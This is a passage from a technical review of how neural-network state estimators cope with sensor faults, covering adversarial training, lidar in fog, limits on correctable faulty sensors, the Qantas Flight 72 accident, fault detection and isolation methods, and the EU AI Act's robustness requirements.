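$$|f(X+\delta_1)-y| - |f(X+\delta_2)-y| \le |f(X+\delta_1)-f(X)| + |f(X+\delta_2)-f(X)|$$

The extra error that the new fault causes compared with the familiar one is at most the sum of the distances that the two faults move the estimate. Dai and colleagues proved a similar bound for the average loss of a classifier under two attacks.

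Training can reduce the second distance directly. But nobody can calculate the first until the new fault is known, and it shrinks only if making the network less sensitive to the familiar error also makes it less sensitive to the new one. The bound explains why the penalty might help with unforeseen attacks, but doesn't guarantee that the penalty will help.

An engineer could update an estimator in the same way, by adding each newly recorded fault to the simulation and retraining on the old and new faults together. Sensor faults aren't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses as attacks are, so new kinds of fault may appear less often than new attacks. But when a new kind of fault first occurs, the estimator still won't have trained on it.

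### Lidar in real fog

*Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training* (Batten and Lomuscio, 2025) tested adversarial training on real fog instead of a simulated disturbance. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and fog can reflect a pulse back before it reaches an object, so the sensor reports a point that is too close. Batten and Lomuscio trained a detector of cars, cyclists and pedestrians on 3,469 scans recorded in clear weather, then tested it on 1,847 other clear scans and 1,732 scans recorded in fog.

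The fog was only partly new to the network. Before the search for worst-case errors, a program moved the points with the weakest and most distant reflections onto a ring close to the scanner, roughly as fog does. The search then changed each point's brightness and position within set limits. The method requires knowing how fog changes a scan, but not physically simulating the fog.

The table gives average precision in clear weather and then in fog, for objects of medium difficulty. A perfect detector would score 100.

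| Training data | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans | 69.4 / 40.0 | 43.7 / 21.0 | 32.8 / 17.5 |
| Simulated fog | 30.8 / 31.9 | 16.6 / 10.1 | 3.9 / 10.0 |
| Adversarial scans | 68.1 / 36.3 | 42.7 / 24.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |
| Clear scans and simulated fog | 69.7 / 43.3 | 35.7 / 18.9 | 23.8 / 24.2 |
| Clear and adversarial scans | 72.8 / 45.1 | 39.5 / 19.9 | 31.7 / 30.4 |

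Training on clear and adversarial scans together gave the best results in fog for cars and pedestrians. It also did better than training on a mixture of clear scans and simulated fog on every reported score. But the detector was slightly worse at finding cyclists in fog than with ordinary training, and training on adversarial scans alone made it worse at finding cars in fog. Fog still lowered the best score for cars from 72.8 to 45.1.

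These scores don't show how much of the gain came from the worst-case search and how much from the fog-like starting points. If most of it came from the starting points, the result is closer to fault augmentation with a rough simulation than to protection against an unforeseen disturbance. The result does show that a simulated fault can help without being physically exact, which is encouraging for engineers who know roughly how a sensor fails but have no detailed model of the failure.

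### When broad augmentation does generalise

A broader set of simulated faults is more likely to include one similar to the next real fault. In the image experiments, adding a few alterations similar to a given corruption lowered the error on it much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. A network could therefore train on many different alterations and still benefit from the few that are relevant.

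For sensors, this suggests choosing simulated faults with different effects. Lasting offsets, independent noise, repeated readings, changes of scale and shifts in time would represent a wider range of faults than five versions of drift. Direction, duration and the choice of channel should vary too. Training on such varied faults may reduce accuracy on clean data more for a small estimator than for an image classifier, since sensor dropout alone noticeably raised the clean error in the satellite and racing data.

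Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting the kinds of corruption into separate sets for training, validation and testing. ImageNet-C has only 15 kinds, which makes it easy to tune a method to them by accident. An engineer with ten simulated faults could train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this for each fault. Similar faults, such as straight and curved drift, should be left out together, or the test will be too easy. If the error on a group of faults rises sharply when that group is left out of training, the network probably isn't learning to handle it from the others.

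Broad training would also correct the harmful rule in the example with two thermometers. Suppose the simulated faults add 2° to the first thermometer in some examples and subtract 2° from the second in others. Readings of 20° and 18° can then come from a true temperature of either 18° or 20°. If the two faults are equally common, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is 19°. The network no longer relies entirely on the wrong thermometer, but its estimate is off by 1° in either case, and training on more simulated faults can't enable it to identify which thermometer is right.

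## Which faults can training not correct, and what has to be added?

Disagreement between two thermometers shows that at least one is wrong, but a common-cause fault can shift both equally, so that they still agree. If all three sensors from the earlier example develop an offset of +1° at a true temperature of 20°, the estimate rises by 1° whatever the weights are.

A neural network can't do better from these readings alone. Ignoring sensor noise, it receives 21°, 21° and 21°, the same readings that three healthy sensors would give when the true value is 21°. It therefore has to give the same estimate in both cases.

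Adding common-cause faults to the training data barely reduces the error they cause. Suppose the temperature varies around 20° with a standard deviation of 5°, and the offset shared by all the sensors has a standard deviation of 1°. The most accurate linear estimate then multiplies every deviation from 20° by 25/26, or about 0.96. A shared offset of 1° moves this estimate by 0.96° instead of 1°, but the estimate also understates every real change by 4%. Training would remove most of the offset only if the temperature varied less than the offset did, and measuring such a steady temperature would be of little use.

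The missing information has to come from another source. If the thermometers sit in an insulated tank whose heater is off, a 1° jump within a second can't be a real temperature change, and a network that also receives the heater's power and the earlier readings could learn this. But if the offset grows over several hours while the heater is on, it looks like ordinary warming.

### How several sensors fail at once

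Aircraft provide the best-documented examples. The Airbus A320 family has three Pitot tubes, three static-pressure measurements and three angle-of-attack vanes, according to *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024). Flight computers commonly compare such readings by majority vote. The vote works if one sensor fails, but two sensors that fail in the same way at the same time can outvote the healthy one.

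The review lists several events that can cause this. Supercooled water can freeze on several probes as an aircraft flies through it. Lightning can damage or melt several probes, and damage to the aircraft's nose can disturb the airflow around them. Maintenance crews sometimes leave the covers on the Pitot tubes, so the pressure reading is stuck at a wrong value.

These events are harder to simulate than a single bias because the same cause doesn't always produce the same error, and some causes may be unknown. The review therefore treats generalisation to unfamiliar faults as a main concern. The tests on unseen faults in SensorFault-Bench give little reason to expect that training alone will achieve this generalisation.

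### How many faulty sensors can a system tolerate?

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out an exact limit for linear systems. The system's state $x$, such as its temperatures or speeds, changes by a known rule, and $p$ sensors measure it:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)}, \qquad y^{(t)} = C x^{(t)} + e^{(t)}$$

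The error $e^{(t)}$ is zero for every healthy sensor and can take any value for a faulty one. Up to $q$ sensors may be faulty, and the set of faulty sensors stays the same throughout. The estimator doesn't receive a list of them.

Take two possible starting states that differ by $z$. Over $T$ time steps, some sensors would read differently in the two cases and others would not. Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can always recover the true state if and only if, for every nonzero $z$, more than $2q$ sensors would read differently at some point:

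$$\big|\text{supp}(Cz) \cup \text{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \text{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\big| > 2q$$

Here $\text{supp}$ is the set of sensors with a nonzero value. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that only $2q$ sensors distinguish state $a$ from state $b$, and that $q$ of them give the readings that belong to $a$ while the other $q$ give those that belong to $b$. The same readings occur whether $a$ is the true state and the second group is faulty or $b$ is the true state and the first group is faulty, so no estimator can reliably identify the true state. This argument holds for any estimator, so the limit applies to a neural network however it is trained.

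No more than $p$ sensors can respond, so the number of faulty sensors must always be less than half. For almost all linear systems, the highest number that an estimator can correct is

$$\lceil p/2 - 1 \rceil$$

At most one faulty sensor can be corrected out of three or four, two out of five, and four out of ten. If three thermometers measure the same temperature, one can fail in any way and the other two still determine the answer. If two can fail, readings of 21°, 21° and 20° fit a true temperature of 21° with one faulty sensor, but also a true temperature of 20° with two. Collecting data over more time steps stops increasing the number of correctable faults once there are as many time steps as variables in the state.

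The exceptions to "almost all" include systems that an engineer might well build. If a car's sideways motion affected only two of its twelve sensors, a single fault in either one could make that motion impossible to recover, even if the other ten worked perfectly. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how many sensors respond to the quantity of interest, which may be far fewer than the number installed.

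The result is too pessimistic for many ordinary faults, because it allows errors of any size and assumes nothing about which states are likely. A network trained on real data can learn which states are common, and a small bias does limited harm even if uncorrected. The result is also too optimistic in some ways, because it assumes noise-free measurements and exact knowledge of how the system changes. A learned estimator has to work with noisy measurements and learns only approximately how the system changes.

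Fawzi and colleagues also looked for a practical way to reach the limit. The best estimator picks the state that implies the fewest faulty sensors, but finding that state takes too much computation in general. An easier version minimises the total disagreement between the readings and the estimated state. With one reading from each of three thermometers, it outputs the middle reading, much as the nonlinear network in the earlier example discounted the reading that disagreed.

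### An unforeseen fault on Qantas Flight 72

Staying within this limit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to output false spikes. These units supply the flight computers with data on airflow and motion. The other two worked normally throughout, but two minutes after the spikes began, the flight-control computers pitched the nose down in response to spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

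The manoeuvre threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. In all, 12 people were seriously hurt. Engineers had written the software's rules by hand in the early 1990s, and it contained no neural network. The accident is relevant here because of how the fault got past those rules.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes the computers' logic in its final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011). The computers compared the three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two deviated significantly from the other values, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This handled isolated spikes well but could not handle several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart.

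Two of the three units were healthy, so taking the middle of the three values at every moment would have ignored the spikes. The rule actually used had a gap that peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed. Nobody had encountered this failure of the faulty unit before, and its manufacturer's safety analysis had not identified it either. The unit's built-in tests did not check for this problem, and it sent the false air data marked as valid.

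The unit's processor probably caused the spikes by labelling the value of one quantity as another. The investigators could not determine what triggered this. They found that it had happened only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation, and that the gap in the software had affected an A330 or A340's flight path only once in 28 million flight hours. The certification rules allowed that rate for an effect of this severity.

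A learned estimator could have a similar gap. Fault augmentation with single spikes would not have covered repeated ones, and random timing would seldom have produced the harmful interval. A search for the worst timing might have found it, but only if an engineer had included repeated spikes in the perturbation set. Airbus was able to redesign the algorithm after the accident because investigators could read the rule and find the 1.2 seconds in it. With a neural network, they would have had to find the weakness by testing.

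### Errors that pass a learned consistency check

One way to catch unfamiliar faults is to check whether the sensor readings are consistent with each other. A model predicts each sensor's reading from the others, and the system raises an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. This check requires only recordings of normal operation, not a list of faults.

*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) tested checks of this kind in a simulated chemical plant. An attacker who controlled several sensors and had full knowledge of the checks could choose false readings that agreed with each other closely enough to pass. The error in an important reading could then be large enough to drive the plant into an unsafe state.

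Neural networks predicted healthy readings more accurately than linear models did, but checks based on neural networks were often much easier to evade. Accuracy on healthy data was therefore a poor guide to which check was safer, as it was for the estimators.

The group reduced the harm by adjusting the alarm thresholds. They tightened the threshold for the sensor where an undetected error could do the most damage and relaxed it where the possible damage was smallest, which kept the total number of false alarms about the same. They tried this only with the linear models. Adjusting the thresholds limits how far false readings can deviate without detection but doesn't rule them out.

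Most accidental faults should be easier to catch than faults designed to pass a check. But a shared cause can make faulty sensors agree by chance. If ice affects three vanes equally, their readings stay consistent with each other, and a check that compares only the vanes won't detect the fault.

### Sensors that fail independently

The most direct remedy is to add sensors, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail together about three times in a million hours. But if 1% of each sensor's failures come from an event that disables all three, that event occurs ten times in a million hours and causes most of the cases in which two or more fail together. Making each sensor more reliable then won't help much unless it also makes the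 shared event rarer.

Engineers therefore place sensors apart and use different types. An estimate computed from other instruments can serve as a different type of backup without new hardware, but it has to be independent too. The Turin group's virtual sensor for the angle of attack takes air pressure as an input, so ice that affected both the pressure probe and the vane could corrupt the estimate as well as the vane's reading.

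An independent instrument may also measure a different quantity. A blocked Pitot tube doesn't affect satellite navigation, but satellite navigation gives speed over the ground. Converting this to airspeed requires the wind speed, which the aircraft doesn't measure directly, as Lima Lopes and colleagues note. An independent source can therefore be precise enough to reveal a large airspeed error but not a small one.

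### Finding the faulty channel

If a system can identify the faulty sensor, it can drop that reading and replace it. In MuViS-C, sensor dropout almost eliminated the loss of accuracy when the system always flagged the faulty channel. Much of the problem is therefore identifying which sensor is faulty.

Most detectors compute a residual, the difference between a reading and an estimate of what it should be. Faults that develop slowly cause problems if the estimate depends on the faulty reading. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023) tested a neural observer, a network that tracks a system's state from its sensor readings. When a sensor failed completely or changed abruptly, the residuals identified it. When a reading shifted smoothly to a wrong level, the residuals showed that there was a fault but not which sensor had it. The observer had adjusted its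 state to follow the faulty signal, which made the residuals shrink again. Noise or an oscillation that grew gradually could still be traced to its sensor after a small delay.

The alarm threshold involves a second difficulty. *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators* gives a detector with a proven upper limit on false alarms. It first chooses a range that contains the noise in any one set of readings with probability $\bar p$. It then computes a region that must contain the network's prediction as long as the noise in all its inputs stays within that range. An alarm follows if the next reading lies outside this region, widened to allow for the new reading's own noise. If the network uses the current readings and those from the $N$ previous steps, the chance of a false alarm at each step is at most

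$$1 - \bar p^{\,N+2}$$

With $\bar p = 0.999$ and $N = 10$, this is 1.2%. One check per second could produce up to 43 false alarms an hour. Guaranteeing no more than one an hour requires $\bar p$ of about 0.99998. For a single sensor with normally distributed noise, the accepted noise range then widens from 3.3 to 4.2 standard deviations, so more small faults go undetected.

The guarantee assumes that the noise is independent from one step to the next and of known size, and that the network's predictions are accurate. It covers only false alarms. A limit on missed faults would require assumptions about the faults, which an engineer has no basis for making when a fault is unforeseen.

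### The neural double observer

A team in Toulouse from Airbus and the research laboratory LAAS-CNRS has built the neural double observer, a system that detects a faulty air-data sensor, identifies it and replaces its reading without interruption. Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues presented it in 2026 in *Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis*. The system monitors the angle of attack, total pressure and static pressure, and also uses satellite navigation, inertial measurements and the positions of the control surfaces.

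Each monitored sensor has two models:

- The **static model** estimates the sensor's reading from other data at the same moment. It is a collection of decision trees trained on individual points in flight.
- The **dynamic model** estimates the reading from how the flight has developed. It is a recurrent network trained on sequences of flight data.

Using both a static and a recurrent model helps because they fail in different ways. The static model doesn't accumulate errors over time, but its estimate can be wrong as soon as an input is faulty. The recurrent model can continue from earlier values when a reading becomes unusable, but its errors can build up the longer it does so.

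The system works in three steps:

1. It compares each measurement with the estimates. A large residual signals a fault.
2. It updates its figures for how uncertain the estimates are. As long as there is no fault, it uses conformal prediction, which derives error ranges from errors observed in the past. Once it detects a fault, it has no trustworthy measurement to compare with, so it calculates how the uncertainty grows as it passes through the model.
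3. It combines the available values by weighted least squares, which gives the more certain values more weight.

For example, suppose the vane has failed. The dynamic model gives an angle of attack of 4.0° with a typical error of 0.2°, and the static model gives 4.6° with a typical error of 0.4°. Weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its squared error gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a combined estimate of 4.12°. If the dynamic model's typical error later grows to 0.8° and the two estimates stay the same, the weights swap and the combined estimate becomes 4.48°.

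The team trained the models on about 100 hours of flight-test data from a single-aisle airliner, then simulated ice that made the angle-of-attack sensor less sensitive. They plotted the results but gave no numbers for accuracy, missed faults or false alarms, so the system can't be compared with the trained defences.

The design also assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time. How restrictive this is depends on what counts as a sensor. If the system monitors one combined value from all three vanes, ice on all three is a single fault, and the pressures and inertial data can still reveal it. Ice that affects both the vanes and the Pitot tubes violates the assumption, and the team's review lists icing as an event that can disturb several sensors at once.

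### Physical laws as constraints

Physical laws also provide information that doesn't depend on a sensor. *Hybrid Kalman filter and physics informed long short term memory* (2026) uses them to diagnose faults in angle-of-attack sensors. Its simplified model of the aircraft includes each sensor's bias and gain, so a Kalman filter can track changes in them as well as in the aircraft's motion.

A physical law can also be built into an estimator's training. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) propose this as an alternative to adversarial training for power grids, where operators need the voltage and its phase angle at every connection point, or bus. Their network takes the measured power entering or leaving the grid at each of 118 buses and outputs the voltages and angles, along with a cleaned-up version of the power measurements.

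The training score has four parts. Two measure the errors in voltage and angle. The other two measure the difference between the network's power outputs and the power calculated from its estimated voltages and angles with the equations for alternating current. One covers active power, which does useful work, and the other covers reactive power, which flows back and forth. A network that outputs a physically impossible combination of voltages, angles and power gets a worse score.

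It is hard to choose how much weight each part should have, so the network learns the weights during training. For parts $L_m$ with adjustable numbers $s_m$, it minimises

$$\sum_m \Big(\tfrac{1}{2} e^{-2 s_m} L_m + s_m\Big)$$

For a given $L_m$, the best $s_m$ makes $e^{-2s_m}$ equal to $1/L_m$. A part with a large error thus gets a small weight and can't dominate merely because of its size. A penalty also discourages the network from giving the two physics parts less total weight than the others. In practice, the physics parts dominated for about the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, and their weight later settled at about 0.38 times that of the voltage and angle errors.

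The group trained the network on 14,822 simulated snapshots of normal operation, with ordinary measurement noise but no attacks or faults. They then tested it on false readings in three areas of the grid. These were computed to fit a physically possible but incorrect state, so standard checks would accept them. In a stricter version of the test, the false readings also had almost the same small mismatches with the grid equations as the true readings.

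The table gives the average of the voltage errors (as a fraction of the nominal voltage) and the angle errors (in radians), in thousandths.

| Training | False readings | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned during training | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Fixed weights | 6.4 | 17.6 |
| Final learned weights, used from the start | 11.7 | 26.4 |
| The group's earlier network, retrained | 14.0 | 45.1 |

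Learning the weights gave the lowest error in every area. Averaged over both tests, it reduced the error by 55% compared with fixed weights and by 72% compared with using the final weights from the start. The second comparison suggests that how the weights change during training matters more than their final values.

This experiment tests only how to balance the parts of the score, because all four networks were trained with physical constraints and none with adversarial training. It therefore doesn't show that physical constraints can replace adversarial training. The group also reports no error for unaltered readings, so the relative increase in error is unknown.

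The false readings in this test fit a possible state of the grid, so checking them against physical laws can't expose them. If the grid were actually in that state, its sensors would give almost the same readings, and a network whose estimate stayed close to the original state would be wrong. The better network may have succeeded by responding less to unusual readings. That is reasonable if such states almost never occur, but it could be dangerous in an emergency, when the grid may be in a state far from any in the training data. Testing the networks on rare but genuine states would help to distinguish robustness from a failure to respond.

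### A fallback when readings disagree

When a system can tell that something is wrong but not which readings to trust, it can choose an action that is safe whichever sensors are faulty. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method for robots. The engineer lists the possible fault patterns, each a set of sensors that could fail together. For each pattern, the robot runs a separate Kalman filter that leaves out the sensors in that set. If the actual pattern is on the list, at least one filter uses only healthy sensors.

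The controller looks for a movement that keeps the robot safe under every filter's estimate. If there is none, it compares the estimates in pairs. When two disagree, another filter makes an estimate without either set of suspect sensors, and the controller discards either of the two that is too far from this third estimate. If there is still no safe movement, it discards the estimates that fit their own sensors' readings worst until a safe movement exists. In case studies of a mobile robot avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft approaching another, this method stayed within the safety limits, while a controller without it did not.

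The number of filters grows quickly. With ten sensors, the method needs 55 filters to cover the ten patterns in which one sensor fails, and 1,035 to cover the 45 patterns in which two fail together. Its guarantee also requires enough sensors to track the robot after removing those in any two patterns, much like the condition that Fawzi and colleagues derived. If ice can disable every air-data sensor, the guarantee covers that failure only if the list includes the pattern, and the remaining instruments then have to be sufficient on their own.

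A simpler fallback is to hand control to a person or switch to a mode that doesn't need the estimate. On Flight 72, the captain distrusted the fluctuating display and flew with the standby instruments and the first officer's display. In the first Lexus run without fault training, a safety driver took over. These fallbacks depend on someone noticing the problem in time and having another source of information. The simpler mode must also be safe at that moment, which is less certain for a car that is already sliding than for one on a straight road.

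### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats accidental faults and deliberate manipulation separately. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. The article says that redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may achieve this, but it doesn't prescribe a training method or set a maximum error during a fault.

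A separate paragraph of *Article 15*, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use them. Adversarial training could be one such measure, but the law doesn't mention it. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article doesn't explicitly require them to state its accuracy when a sensor fails, although the experiments in earlier sections show that this can differ severalfold from its accuracy when all sensors work. Under the same article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for both accuracy and robustness.

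*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis by legal scholars, interprets both requirements to mean that AI systems must be resilient against disruptions to their performance. It also identifies legal challenges in applying the requirements.

The requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products under EU safety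 legislation.

Many learned estimators may fall outside these rules. The amendment narrows the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A virtual sensor meant only to save fuel has no such function, even inside a product that the safety legislation covers.

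Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to a sideslip or angle-of-attack estimator. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The detailed rules on sensor faults in these vehicles will therefore have to come from each sector's own laws.
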